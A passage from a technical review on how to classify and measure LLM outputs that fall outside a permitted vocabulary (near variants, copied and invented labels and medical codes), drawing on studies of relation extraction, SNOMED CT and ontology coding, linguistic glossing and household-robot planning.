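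Wesslund and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the much smaller size of the induced ontologies, which left fewer relations to confuse. But these ontologies also contained relations chosen to fit the same passages. If Gemini had added driven_by to the list, the same answer from Llama would have counted as a correct item instead of an error. Giving the models an equally short ontology induced from another company's report could separate the two explanations. The study also did not measure recall, so it is unclear how many facts each ontology allowed the models to capture.

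The study also does not show whether Llama copied or invented its relations outside the allowed vocabulary. Wesslund and colleagues describe these relations as linguistically natural, but they did not list them or search the passages for them.

### Sorting a real list: Worked_For, Killed and Piano

Wadhwa and colleagues published a list of relations that a model produced outside the allowed set. They used CoNLL04, a dataset of news sentences with five relations (Kill, Work_For, Live_In, Located_In and OrgBased_In). They gave Flan-T5 Large, a model with 760 million parameters, the names of the relations and seven worked examples. It produced more than 120 different relations outside the set. The model is now of historical interest, but its labels are a good test of any sorting scheme. The table shows some of them, sorted by hand.

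| Group | Labels |
|---|---|
| Same relation in another form | Works_For, Works_for, WorkedFor, Worked_For, Worked_for, worked for, Killed, Killing, located_in |
| Same event, but subject and object change places | Killed_By |
| Related meaning | Assassinates, Hometown |
| A different relation | Spouse, Birth_Place, Owner |
| Entity types from the prompt | Person, Location, Org |
| Unclear without the sentence | Piano, Summer, Statue |

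The model may have copied the label Piano from a sentence about a piano, or the label may have no connection with the text. The list gives the labels without their sentences, so readers cannot tell which. The same is true of every label in the table, but it hardly matters for Worked_For, which is so close to Work_For that its origin is fairly obvious.

Items like Worked_For are near variants, meaning outside items that differ from an allowed one only in spelling, inflection or wording. Without a class of their own, they are counted as copied or invented depending on whether the input happens to contain the same word. In Wadhwa and colleagues' prompts, one sentence describes Oswald as the gunman "who killed President Kennedy", and another describes Sirhan as "the lone assassin". If a model answered Killed for both, a program would count the first as copied and the second as invented, even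 though both answers contain the same mistake and replacing Killed with Kill would fix both.

Near variants also inflate counts of distinct items. Six of Flan's labels are spellings of "works for" or "worked for". A program that ignores case, spaces, underscores and verb endings would reduce all six to Work_For.

The order of the tests also matters. Suppose a model produces 20 outside items. Eight are near variants, and five of those eight also occur in the text. Of the other 12, three occur in the text and nine do not.

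| Procedure | Near variants | Copied | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No class for near variants | – | 8 | 12 |
| Search the text, then compare with the vocabulary | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Compare with the vocabulary, then search the text | 8 | 3 | 9 |

The copied share is 40% or 15% depending on which comparison comes first, and the invented share is 60% or 45% depending on whether near variants have their own class. Comparing items with the vocabulary first is usually better, because a near variant can be repaired without looking at the text. The outside rate must then include copied items, near variants and invented items.

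Under a loose rule for near variants, a program might replace Killed_By with Kill, which would turn the victim into the killer unless the program also swapped subject and object. In one of Wadhwa and colleagues' examples, the sentence states that President Garfield "was shot by Charles J. Guiteau", and the model returned (James A. Garfield, Shot_By, Charles J. Guiteau). The relation is a copied item and the triple is true, but renaming the relation Kill would make Garfield the assassin. Numeric codes should have no near-variant class, because a small difference in digits can mean a different disease, and a code outside one terminology, such as the 787-2 that Born and colleagues report, can be valid in another.

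### Copies that the model completes

Some items are partly copied and partly made up. Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues (2025) classified such errors in *Kastor*. They trained small models to extract up to seven facts about a person, such as names and dates of birth and death, from the opening of the person's Wikipedia article. An annotator sorted the wrong values into nine categories. These are values rather than labels from a list, so only the text test applies. The last column gives the result of an exact search.

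| Category | Relevant words in the text | Value produced | Found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual hallucination | (no year of birth) | 1944 | no |
| Abusive completion | May 2014 | 2014-05-14 | no |
| Illogical and abusive completion | 7 october 2019 | 2019-october 2019 | no |
| Typographic minor issue | Françoise Abanda | Fran%C3%A7oise Abanda | no |
| Stuttered generation | Mao Ichimichi | Mao Ichimichi Mao | no |
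| Mixed context error | Stephen Edward Smith; Jean Ann Kennedy | Stephen Ann Kennedy | no |
| Wrong value | Jeremy Larroux, better known as Laylow | Jeremy Larroux, as the alias | yes |
| Incomplete context error | Mariano Garchitorena y Chereau | Mariano Garchitorena | yes |
| Larger context error | Lenilson Batista de Jesús, also known as Lenilson Batista | Lenilson Batista de Jesús | yes |

An exact search fails for six of the nine values, but only 1944 has no basis in the text. A rule that looks up each word separately would accept Stephen Ann Kennedy, a person who does not exist, because all three names are in the article.

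Abusive completion is the hardest category to classify as copied or invented. In one example, the article gives a man's death as May 2014, and the model added a day, the 14th. This is partly due to the output format, which accepts only a full date as a date of death, so the model could not record the month without making up a day. The correct answer was to leave the date out and give only the year of death, which has its own field.

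The date 2014-05-14 has a correct year and month but an invented day, so the best solution is to test the parts separately and record the item as a partial copy. Counting the whole date as either copied or invented would hide this distinction, which matters more as models improve. In Ringwald and colleagues' tests, a model trained only on the more complete records made many errors, mostly wrong values but also many factual hallucinations. Models trained on more varied records made far fewer errors, and these were more often abusive completions than factual hallucinations.

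Labels can have the same defect. If a model answered driven_by_divestments for the net cash sentence, it would have copied the first two words from the text and invented the third, since the sentence mentions only "investing activities".

### Words from the prompt, chance matches and paraphrases

Flan's labels Person, Location and Org probably came from the prompt. The instructions named the entity types location, organization and person, and the worked examples gave each entity a tag such as Org. An item found only in the instructions or examples counts as invented, because neither is part of the source text. Such items are still worth recording separately, because the developer can fix them by rewriting the prompt. Matching parts of words can mislead here too, since "Org" occurs in "George".

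An item's origin is harder to establish when the prompt and the source text share words, which some prompts make likely. Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues choose a worked example that resembles the test sentence. For a sentence about *Super Capers*, a film written by Ray Griggs, the example is about *English Without Tears*, written by Terence Rattigan. If the model produced written_by as an item outside the allowed vocabulary, it would match both. By the definition it would be copied, since it occurs in the source text, but only an experiment could show where the model got it. If the item disappears when the worked example changes, the example was probably the cause.

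An invented item can also occur in the text by chance, and the longer the text, the more likely this is. If a word makes up a fraction f of ordinary writing, the probability that it occurs at least once in a text of L words is roughly

P = 1 − (1 − f)^L

A word that occurs once in 10,000 words has a 0.25% chance of appearing in a 25-word sentence, a 1.2% chance in a 125-word passage, and a chance of over 99.9% in a 100,000-word report. The formula wrongly treats words as independent, and it underestimates the chance for words related to the subject of the text. Even so, an item should be compared only with the passage that the model was given for that answer, as Wesslund and colleagues did, and not with the whole document. If the model reads the whole document at once, a match with a common word is weak evidence of copying.

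An evaluator can estimate the rate of chance matches by comparing the same outside items with a different text of similar length and subject. Suppose 50% of the items match their own text and 20% match the other one. If invented items match by chance 20% of the time, the copied share is (0.50 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 37.5%.

Whether a paraphrase counts as copied depends on the definition. If the text says a company "was set up in 1987", the relation founded_in fails every rule that compares strings, but a judge will probably accept it because its meaning comes from the text. It is better to reserve "copied" for items whose wording comes from the text, and to record separately whether the text supports the item. Otherwise, switching from string matching to a judge will look like a change in the model's behaviour.

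One way to check support is to make the model quote its evidence, as in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*. For founded_in, the quotation would be "was set up in 1987", which a program can find by string matching. A match shows that the phrase is in the source, but a person or a judge model still has to decide whether it supports the relation.

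### What to report

A paper that separates copied from invented items should state its matching rule, the order of its tests and how well its results agree with those of human coders. The rule should be specific enough for someone else to program. For example, a paper might say, "We lowercased all items, replaced underscores with spaces and stemmed each word. We compared outside items first with the allowed vocabulary and then, as whole words, with the passage in the prompt." If the rule uses a threshold, the paper should also report results for a second threshold to show how much the counts change.

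Wadhwa and colleagues set a useful example for checking agreement with human coders. Three annotators reviewed each output that an exact comparison with the reference answers had marked as wrong, and the researchers overruled the comparison only if all three agreed that the output was valid. They did so for 92 of 183 outputs on CoNLL04 and 108 of 209 on a dataset of drug side effects, so about half of the supposed errors were valid. The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. However, the annotators judged whether a relation could "be reasonably derived from the text", which is a test of support, so coders identifying copied items need a narrower instruction.

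Ringwald and colleagues relied on a single expert annotator and argue that more annotators would introduce noise. But with only one, we can't tell whether the boundary between, say, a completed copy and a factual hallucination is clear enough for others to apply. It is better to measure disagreement between annotators than to avoid it, because it provides useful information about the categories.

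If a model acts as judge, two figures describe its quality: s, the share of invented items that it flags, and t, the share of other items that it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate such figures from cases that humans have also labelled. They make it possible to correct the judge's result. If the judge flags a share p of the items, the true share x follows from p = s·x + (1 − t)(1 − x), which gives

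x = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Sinha's judge has s = 0.67 and t = 0.93, so a flagged share of 10% would mean a true share of 5%, and a flagged share of 30% would mean a true share of 38%. The uncorrected figures would understate the difference between two such models.

The correction works badly if the judge is weak, because the denominator is close to zero and small errors in s and t have a large effect. A judge may also assess one model's output better than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a case in which several correction methods ranked two models in the wrong order with high confidence for this reason. Comparing models therefore requires a hand-checked sample from each. Ten decisions are too few, because even if all ten are correct, the lower limit of the Wilson interval is only 72%, compared with 96% for 100 out of 100.

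Researchers should publish the outside items with their source texts. Readers can then apply another matching rule and check whether the source sentence for a label like Piano mentions a piano.

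## Invented items: what models produce when they must recall the vocabulary

When a model has to recall medical codes from training, nearly all of its codes outside the allowed vocabulary count as invented, so separating them from copied ones reveals little. Examining the codes themselves reveals more, because some break the rules of their numbering system, some were valid until a few years ago, and some are real codes from a different terminology.

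### How a model writes a code that names nothing

The SNOMED CT identifier for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, is 46621007. According to SNOMED International's *SCTID Representation*, the digits contain no information about the meaning, so nobody can work out the number from the name. But they have a structure. The last digit, 7, is a check digit that depends on all the others. The two digits before it, 00, distinguish a concept's identifier from a description's, according to SNOMED International's *Partition Identifier*. Some longer identifiers also contain a namespace, which identifies the organisation that issued them.

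A language model writes such a number a few digits at a time. It can learn from the many codes in its training text how long they are, how they tend to begin and that 00 often comes just before the end. To get the rest right, it must have been trained on text that contains this particular number together with the word "atelectasis". If it has not, it still gives most of its probability to strings of the right form. Suppose a model predicts all but two digits with certainty and gives every option for those two the same probability. Each of 100 strings then has a probability of 1%, and only one of them is the right code.

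An invented item can look valid. In an experiment with doctors' notes, *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) reports answers such as Z99.999W, which has the format of an ICD-10 code but corresponds to no diagnosis.

Invented SNOMED CT codes are easier to detect because each code ends in a check digit. Of the ten strings from 46621000 to 46621009, only the one ending in 7 is valid. SNOMED International's *Check-digit* says the digit is meant to detect typing and copying errors, but it can also reveal guesses. A model that has memorized the whole code will reproduce the check digit too, but one that has made up some of the other digits has a one in ten chance of getting it right unless it carries out the Verhoeff calculation, a chain of table look-ups over every digit.

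Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical reason to expect such guesses. They treat the model as a classifier that has to tell valid statements from plausible wrong ones, and count a statement as "accepted" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If m is the share of statements that the model misclassifies in this way, its error rate when it writes text satisfies

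error rate ≥ 2m − (number of valid statements / number of plausible wrong ones) − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and is normally small after pretraining, the first stage of training on a large body of text. Their main example is birthdays. No pattern connects a person with a date, so a model cannot recognize a birthday it has never seen, and m is high. Each person also has 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, so the fraction in the middle is small. Medical codes are the same kind of fact, with far more than 364 wrong answers for each right one.

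Under a related bound, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. But both bounds cover errors of every kind, and those errors could all be real codes given for the wrong diseases, so the bounds don't predict how many codes a model will invent.

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it can't recall a code. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score.

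Models recall identifiers much more easily when they resemble the names they stand for. *From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) compared gene symbols, such as TP53 for "tumor protein p53", with the arbitrary numbers that two biomedical ontologies assign to their terms. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave the right symbol for 95.3% of proteins. It gave the right number for 35.6% of terms from the Gene Ontology (GO) and 8.8% of terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), which covers the signs and symptoms of disease.

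They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 200 pairs of terms and identifiers from each vocabulary. It memorized many of the GO numbers but few of the HPO ones. Only training on the gene symbols improved its answers for terms it hadn't trained on. This would be expected if arbitrary codes have to be learned one by one.

### Three models, four settings and 272 discharge summaries

Born and colleagues used four settings in their SNOMED CT study. They counted a code as hallucinated if it was not in the US release of 1 March 2025, the current one at the time.

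In the end-to-end setting, the model reads a note and returns every medical term with its code and character position. In the mention setting, it gives the occurrence number of the term instead of its character position. The oracle-span setting supplies the terms and their positions, up to 50 at a time. In the retrieval setting, the model extracts the terms itself and then chooses each code from the five concepts with the most similar names.

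| Setting and model | Non-existent, all codes | Non-existent, distinct codes | Malformed, distinct codes | Retired, distinct codes | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 19.5% | 18.7% | 4.6% | 16.3% |
| End-to-end, Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 42.2% | 41.6% | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| End-to-end, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.8% | 55.0% | 54.5% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Mention, GPT-5.2 | 13.6% | 28.3% | 27.7% | 4.6% | 55.4% |
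| Mention, Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 24.9% | 24.8% | 4.7% | 61.2% |
| Mention, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8% | 34.5% | 34.1% | 4.3% | 44.1% |
| Oracle span, GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 38.2% | 36.9% | 4.3% | – |
| Oracle span, Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 34.5% | 34.1% | 4.5% | – |
| Oracle span, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 52.5% | 51.5% | 4.0% | – |
| Retrieval, GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 18.7% |
| Retrieval, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.6% | 22.6% |
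| Retrieval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.6% | 22.1% |

Without retrieval, 19.5% to 55.0% of distinct codes did not exist. These rates are well above those for all codes, counting repeats, because the models repeated real codes much more often than non-existent ones. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.5 had returned 1,000 codes in the end-to-end setting, 300 of them distinct. At the rates in the table, 165 of the distinct codes would not exist, and they would make up 188 of the answers, or about 1.1 each. The other 135 would make up 812 answers, or about six each. A few non-existent codes recurred often, but most appeared only once or a few times, so the models do not seem to have memorized many wrong codes and more likely generated new digits each time.

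The check digit errors support this. Between 96% and 99% of the distinct non-existent codes were malformed, and in most settings the fault was nearly always a wrong check digit. If the models had chosen digits at random, about 90% of the results would have failed the check. The actual figure is higher partly because a made-up number that passes may belong to a real concept, in which case it counts as a wrong code rather than a non-existent one.

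Some statements in the paper do not match its tables. The highest rate among distinct codes is 52.5% in the text but 55.0% in a table. The conclusion's range of 20% to nearly 55% for non-existent codes is true only of distinct codes. According to the conclusion, roughly a third of the erroneous codes are also malformed, but the tables imply that nearly all of them are. Born and colleagues probably meant the average share of malformed codes among all distinct codes, right or wrong, which is close to a third.

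For all three models, the terms that most often led to non-existent codes were mainly short blood-test abbreviations, such as MCV, MCH and RDW. To see whether such terms had a valid code, Born and colleagues checked the 100 terms with the most non-existent codes for each model in the mention setting. Between 66% and 75% of them had a code in the reference annotations, so a correct answer usually existed.

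All three models produced more non-existent codes when they were told where the terms were (the oracle-span setting) than when they extracted the terms themselves (the mention setting), a result Born and colleagues call paradoxical. A simple explanation is that models can skip difficult terms when they do the extraction, while the oracle-span prompt required a code for every term.

The prompts also allow a rough test of Kalai and colleagues' point about guessing. The end-to-end prompt told the model to write 000000000 if it was uncertain, while the mention and oracle-span prompts did not offer this option. The rates of non-existent codes were still similar. But the settings differ in other ways, and the placeholder is a non-existent code. If Born and colleagues counted it as one, using it would not have lowered a model's rate.

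### Whether retrieval costs accuracy

Retrieval almost eliminated non-existent codes, but F1 fell. GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 18.7% with retrieval, compared with 55.4% when it extracted and coded the terms unaided. Born and colleagues conclude that retrieval severely reduces the number of concepts a model finds.

However, the two scores may not measure the same thing. GPT-5.2 had a precision of 72.3% in the mention setting, but it gave the right code for only 29.8% of terms in the oracle-span setting. It may have picked out the easy terms in the mention setting. But Born and colleagues also interpret recall in that setting as the share of terms that a model finds, which suggests that a term may have counted as correct even with the wrong code.

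On their main measure, however, retrieval made the coding better, though still poor. This measure divides the number of characters that both the model and the reference assign to a concept by the number that either assigns to it. When retrieval replaced the mention setting, the score rose from 5.4% to 11.7% for GPT-5.2, from 9.0% to 14.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 4.8% to 14.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

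A good search step can also give much better results. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) describes a test of 33 models on ICPC-2, a far smaller classification for primary care, with results from a code search engine in the prompt. Most models produced almost no invalid codes, and 28 of the 33 reached an F1 above 0.8. Born and colleagues always retrieved five candidates and did not try to optimize the search. A search by name similarity may well do badly on abbreviations like MCV.

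All the accuracy scores need some caution, because the reference depends partly on where Born and colleagues' own company software starts a term and how specific a code it assigns. The rates of non-existent codes do not have this problem, since they depend only on the official release.

### Frequency in training

The most obvious reason a model fails to recall a code is that it rarely or never saw that code. Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* on four models that are now several generations old. They asked for the identifiers of every concept in GO and in Uberon, an ontology of anatomy, as well as 11,494 concepts from ICD-10 and 30,000 from Wikidata, a general knowledge base. The table shows the share of distinct identifiers the models gave that did not exist and, in brackets, the share of wrong answers that were such identifiers.

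| Vocabulary | Pythia-12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO | 10.6% (6.9%) | 16.6% (11.8%) | 7.6% (6.4%) | 9.6% (7.6%) |
| Uberon | 30.0% (12.1%) | 5.1% (2.0%) | 10.9% (2.3%) | 33.5% (15.9%) |
| ICD-10 | 62.0% (53.6%) | 44.7% (43.5%) | 27.5% (32.6%) | 20.1% (30.2%) |
| Wikidata | 26.4% (2.8%) | 28.2% (28.9%) | 16.9% (11.6%) | 19.3% (15.1%) |

Most of the wrong answers were real identifiers of other concepts, except Pythia's on ICD-10. GO has 42,854 concepts and uses seven-digit numbers, so a number guessed at random would match a real concept about once in 233 attempts. About 90% of GPT-4's distinct GO identifiers were real, although it gave the right one for only 12.7% of the concepts. It had evidently learned which numbers exist, or at least which ranges they fall in, much better than which concept each belongs to.

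A low share of invented identifiers can also mean that a model knows very few. Gemini has the lowest figure in the table, 5.1% on Uberon, but it gave only 237 different identifiers for 15,543 concepts and was almost always wrong. GPT-4 gave 2,971 and invented a third of them. On GO, the identifiers that Pythia, Gemini and GPT-3.5 repeated most belonged mainly to concepts common on the web, while GPT-4's were spread more evenly.

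Bombieri and colleagues measured how common a concept is by counting the web pages that contain both its name and its identifier. They sorted the GO and ICD-10 concepts into 50 groups by this count, then compared the counts with each model's accuracy in each group. The rank correlation ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 for GO and from 0.69 to 0.93 for ICD-10, where 1 would mean that accuracy always rises with frequency. In some of the most frequent groups, GPT-4 got every GO identifier right.

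They also repeated questions at different levels of output randomness. Answers for common concepts stayed the same and were usually right, while answers for rare ones kept changing. This again suggests that a model makes up the digits when it cannot recall a code. With no added randomness, even wrong answers hardly changed, so a developer who repeats a question to detect guesses needs to vary the settings or the language of the prompt.

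Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, reached a similar conclusion with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. They tested nine possible predictors of a correct answer, including the length of the term and its position in the ontology. The best predictors were measures of how much people use the identifier. About 40% of HPO terms are never used to describe a disease in the standard annotations, and the models gave the right identifier for only 0.3% of these.

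Hier and colleagues also found that HPO identifiers beginning with 000 were much easier for the models. They suggest that these numbers split into tokens more predictably. Another possibility is that the ontology's editors assigned low numbers first, so these terms may have had more time to appear in print.

In contrast, Born and colleagues found almost no link between how common a SNOMED CT concept is and how often the models gave a non-existent code for it. They estimated frequency from 100,000 discharge summaries. The correlation was −0.039, so frequency explains less than 0.2% of the variation. The models gave non-existent codes slightly more often for more specific concepts, with a correlation of 0.09.

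These findings are compatible, because a concept can be common in hospital notes while its code hardly ever appears beside its name. Hier and colleagues report that HPO terms occur an average of 30,903 times in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, while their identifiers occur an average of 1.1 times. Born and colleagues also looked only at non-existent codes, so they did not count it as a failure when a model gave the wrong real code for a rare concept. Bombieri and colleagues correlated group averages, which hide the variation between individual concepts and make the trend look stronger.

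Seeing a code with its name in training therefore does seem to help a model recall it correctly. The training experiment by Pericharla and colleagues also supports this, at least for GO. But there is little evidence that frequency determines whether a wrong answer is a non-existent code or a real one.

### Glosses in languages with little data

Linguists who document a language divide its words into morphemes, the smallest parts that have a meaning, and label each one in a gloss. In Tsez, a language of the Caucasus, the last word of the sentence meaning "Who licked the butter out of it?" has the gloss IV-lick-Q-QUOT. "Lick" is the meaning of the stem, and the capitals are grammatical labels, such as Q for a question. Each language has its own set of labels, which a model must learn from sentences that linguists have already glossed.

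Alper, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *CWoMP*, examined the earlier model GlossLM, which writes glosses as free text. They call a gloss illegal if it never occurs in the training data for the language. Across seven languages, 4.27% of the glosses were illegal, but the rate varied by a factor of more than 100 between languages. The last column shows the average share of morphemes in a test sentence that were missing from the training data.

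| Language | Training sentences | Illegal glosses | Morphemes not in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitksan | 31 | 44.84% | 44.6% |
| Lezgi | 701 | 7.07% | 6.4% |
| Natugu | 791 | 5.31% | 4.2% |
| Nyangbo | 2,100 | 0.42% | 2.1% |
| Tsez | 3,558 | 0.95% | 0.7% |
| Uspanteko | 9,774 | 4.02% | 6.9% |
| Arapaho | 39,501 | 4.48% | 4.3% |

Alper and colleagues attribute the high rate for Gitksan to its tiny training set, which must be largely right. But the amount of data does not explain the other rates. Arapaho has by far the most sentences and a higher rate than Nyangbo or Tsez. The rates follow the last column more closely, and this suggests a different interpretation. If almost half of the morphemes in a Gitksan sentence are new, many of the correct glosses are also "illegal", and a perfect model would have a high rate too. (The last column somewhat overstates this, because it treats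 a morpheme's form and its gloss as a pair, and sometimes only the form is new.)

Some of Alper and colleagues' examples of illegal glosses are correct. For a Gitksan sentence about the arrival of the police, GlossLM produced the gloss "police", which is not in the training data. The Gitksan sentence itself contains the English loanword, so the gloss is a copied item as well as correct. In a Tsez sentence, the model produced NEG.PRS.PTCP where the linguists have NEG.PRS.PRT. This looks like another abbreviation of the same label, so it would be a near variant. In another sentence, the model produced "unable" where the speaker said "I can", which is an invented item and wrong. The rate of illegal glosses therefore measures how often glosses fall outside a vocabulary that is itself incomplete.

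### Fabricated, retired or from another vocabulary

An item that seems invented may come from the training data. GlossLM was trained on glosses from many languages, and two linguists whose views appear in *Interdisciplinary Research in Conversation* (2025) noticed that it often used labels unsuited to the language being glossed. The paper leaves open whether the model made up these labels or took them from other linguists' conventions, and suggests searching the training data to find out. In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) did such a search for the names of non-existent software packages and found 38% to 72% of them in large collections of training text, depending on the model.

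Invented codes therefore need at least the following subtypes.

| Subtype | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | A SNOMED CT number with a wrong check digit | Check the format |
| Well-formed but never issued | Z99.999W | Search current and older releases |
| Retired | A SNOMED CT code now marked inactive | Check the code's status, or search older releases |
| From another edition | A code from a British extension of SNOMED CT | Search other editions |
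| From another terminology | 787-2, a LOINC code for a blood test | Search other terminologies |

A retired code counts as an outside item only if the evaluator limits the vocabulary to active codes. The US release still lists retired codes, marked as inactive, and Born and colleagues report them separately from non-existent ones. Counting them raises the share of outside items among Claude Opus 4.6's distinct codes in the mention setting from 24.9% to 29.6%. Even with retrieval, about 0.6% of each model's distinct codes were retired. GPT-5.2 produced no non-existent codes with retrieval, so its retired codes probably came from the retrieved candidates. The developer could remove retired codes from the search index.

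Few of the non-existent codes came from other editions. Codes from other editions have a valid format, and only 0.1% to 1.3% of the distinct codes in the settings without retrieval were both well-formed and non-existent. The models did mix codes from up to ten extensions of SNOMED CT, which hospitals, companies and national health services maintain for their own purposes, and they made up about a dozen other extensions.

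Born and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 tended more than the Claude models to answer with codes from other vocabularies, such as LOINC, a standard for laboratory tests, but they don't say how many. LOINC codes do not have the format of a SNOMED CT identifier, so they are presumably counted among the malformed codes. They may also explain why 27% of GPT-5.2's non-existent codes in the mention setting had an invalid partition identifier, a fault that was rare in most other settings. Some of the codes that look most like fabrications may therefore be real codes from another vocabulary.

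However, a code that matches one in another terminology can still be wrong. For the abbreviation MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell, GPT-5.2 sometimes gave 787-2, the correct LOINC code, but it also gave 33728-7, a LOINC code for the largest dimension of a tumour.

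## Copied items: why words from the source appear in place of allowed ones

Unlike a discharge summary, the net cash sentence contains a phrase the model can copy, "driven by". The model could output such words instead of an allowed relation for at least four reasons.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The model ignores or loses the list | It writes driven_by without regard to the two permitted relations |
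| The list has no element for what the text says | Neither permitted relation can express what drove the net cash |
| The model recognises the concept but misses its label | The text has "bucket", the list has "pail", and the model answers "bucket" |
| The request presupposes something that does not exist | An instruction to load the washing machine, in a house without one |

The same copied item can have any of these causes, but the remedies differ. A shorter list may help a model that loses track of a long one, and definitions may help it find the right label. A developer can add a missing relation to an ontology, but adding washing_machine to a list of the objects in a house doesn't help if the house has no washing machine.

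### Robots, buckets and missing washing machines

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative experiment on these causes in *HEAL*, using planning tasks for household robots. The model receives a task in everyday language and a list of the objects in the scene, each with its current and possible states. It must turn the task into formal goals, which either give an object a state or relate two objects, as in inside(book, carton). The task description is the source text, and the scene list is the allowed vocabulary.

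The tasks came from an existing benchmark with two simulated environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Chakraborty and colleagues altered them in four ways.

| Alteration | Task description | Scene list | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor | Also mentions an absent object, such as a printer to avoid | Unchanged | 438 |
| Synonym | Unchanged ("bucket") | Objects renamed ("pail") | 438 |
| Object removed | Unchanged ("place the books into the carton") | Lacks an object the task needs (book) | 1,260 |
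| Wrong scene | Unchanged | Objects from an unrelated scene | 438 |

They tested 12 models, one of them both with and without "thinking" (written reasoning before the answer). The table gives the results for VirtualHome, with model sizes in billions of parameters where the names state them. The first column of figures is the outside rate for objects on unaltered tasks. The other columns show how often the goals still included an object that the alteration had made unavailable, or an object's old name.

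| Model | Unaltered | Distractor | Synonym | Object removed | Wrong scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7% | 60.5% | 27.4% | 36.6% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | 19.7% | 56.9% | 30.8% | 38.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4% | 81.0% | 28.3% | 46.6% | 66.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 3.6% | 72.7% | 17.1% | 47.6% | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 14B | 5.6% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 39.9% | 69.9% |
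| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 1.6% | 18.9% | 26.4% | 36.3% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5% | 21.0% | 21.8% | 46.7% | 60.1% |
| Mistral Large | 1.6% | 8.7% | 17.1% | 54.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 3.5% | 27.0% | 31.1% | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 0.2% | 36.6% | 45.5% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 0.2% | 7.8% | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 1.3% | 5.2% | 20.0% | 39.0% | 47.1% |
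| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 7.2% | 8.3% | 20.1% |

All these models are from 2024 or 2025, so the rates are out of date, but the pattern across the columns is still useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never used a distractor, yet it had the highest synonym rate of any model. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that synonyms cause the least hallucination overall, but in VirtualHome, by this measure, that is true only of the five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. For the other models, distractors caused less than synonyms did.

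Thinking also had opposite effects on different alterations. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate for synonyms from 20.0% to 7.8%, but raised its rate for wrong scenes from 47.1% to 61.9%. A single cause probably doesn't explain both changes. Reasoning may help a model work out that a pail is a bucket, but it may also lead the model to justify using a washing machine when that item isn't allowed.

In BEHAVIOR, no rate for the altered tasks exceeded 29%, and six of the larger models never went back to an object's old name. BEHAVIOR's instructions, such as placing a modem under a table, are close to the formal goals. VirtualHome's tasks are vaguer. To write an email, for example, the model has to infer that it needs a computer and a keyboard. If plain copying caused most of the errors, BEHAVIOR should have been harder, since its instructions name more of what the goals require. The environments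 differ in other ways too, but many of the VirtualHome errors were probably inferences.

### What removing an object can test

On an unaltered task, copying from the instruction and choosing from the list give the same answer. For example, when the instruction mentions books and the list contains book, inside(book, carton) is correct whether the model copied the word or chose it from the list. A low outside rate on such tasks therefore doesn't prove that the model uses the list.

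Once book is removed from the list, only a model that copies from the instruction can still answer "book"; one that chooses from the list cannot. In one published example, the model produced two books, book.n.01_1 and book.n.01_2. The instruction has the plural "books", but the numbering follows the format of the other entries on the list, so these items are partly copied and partly made up.

A model can also produce the same answer by inference. After reading "wash the clothes", it may add a washing machine that neither the instruction nor the list mentions, which would be an invented item. Chakraborty and colleagues used the reference plans to choose which objects to remove, so the instruction does not always name those objects, and they did not count the named ones separately. Their rates for removed objects are therefore an upper limit on how often models copied them.

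A cleaner test would use two instructions for the same scene, "put the clothes into the washing machine" and "wash the clothes", with no washing machine on the list. Both tasks need the machine but only one names it, so

effect of the word = P(machine in output | named) − P(machine in output | not named)

The distractors come close to a test for copying. Putting books on a shelf doesn't require a printer, so a printer in the goals must come from the instruction. By this measure, copying was very common in the small models of the time and rare in the best ones.

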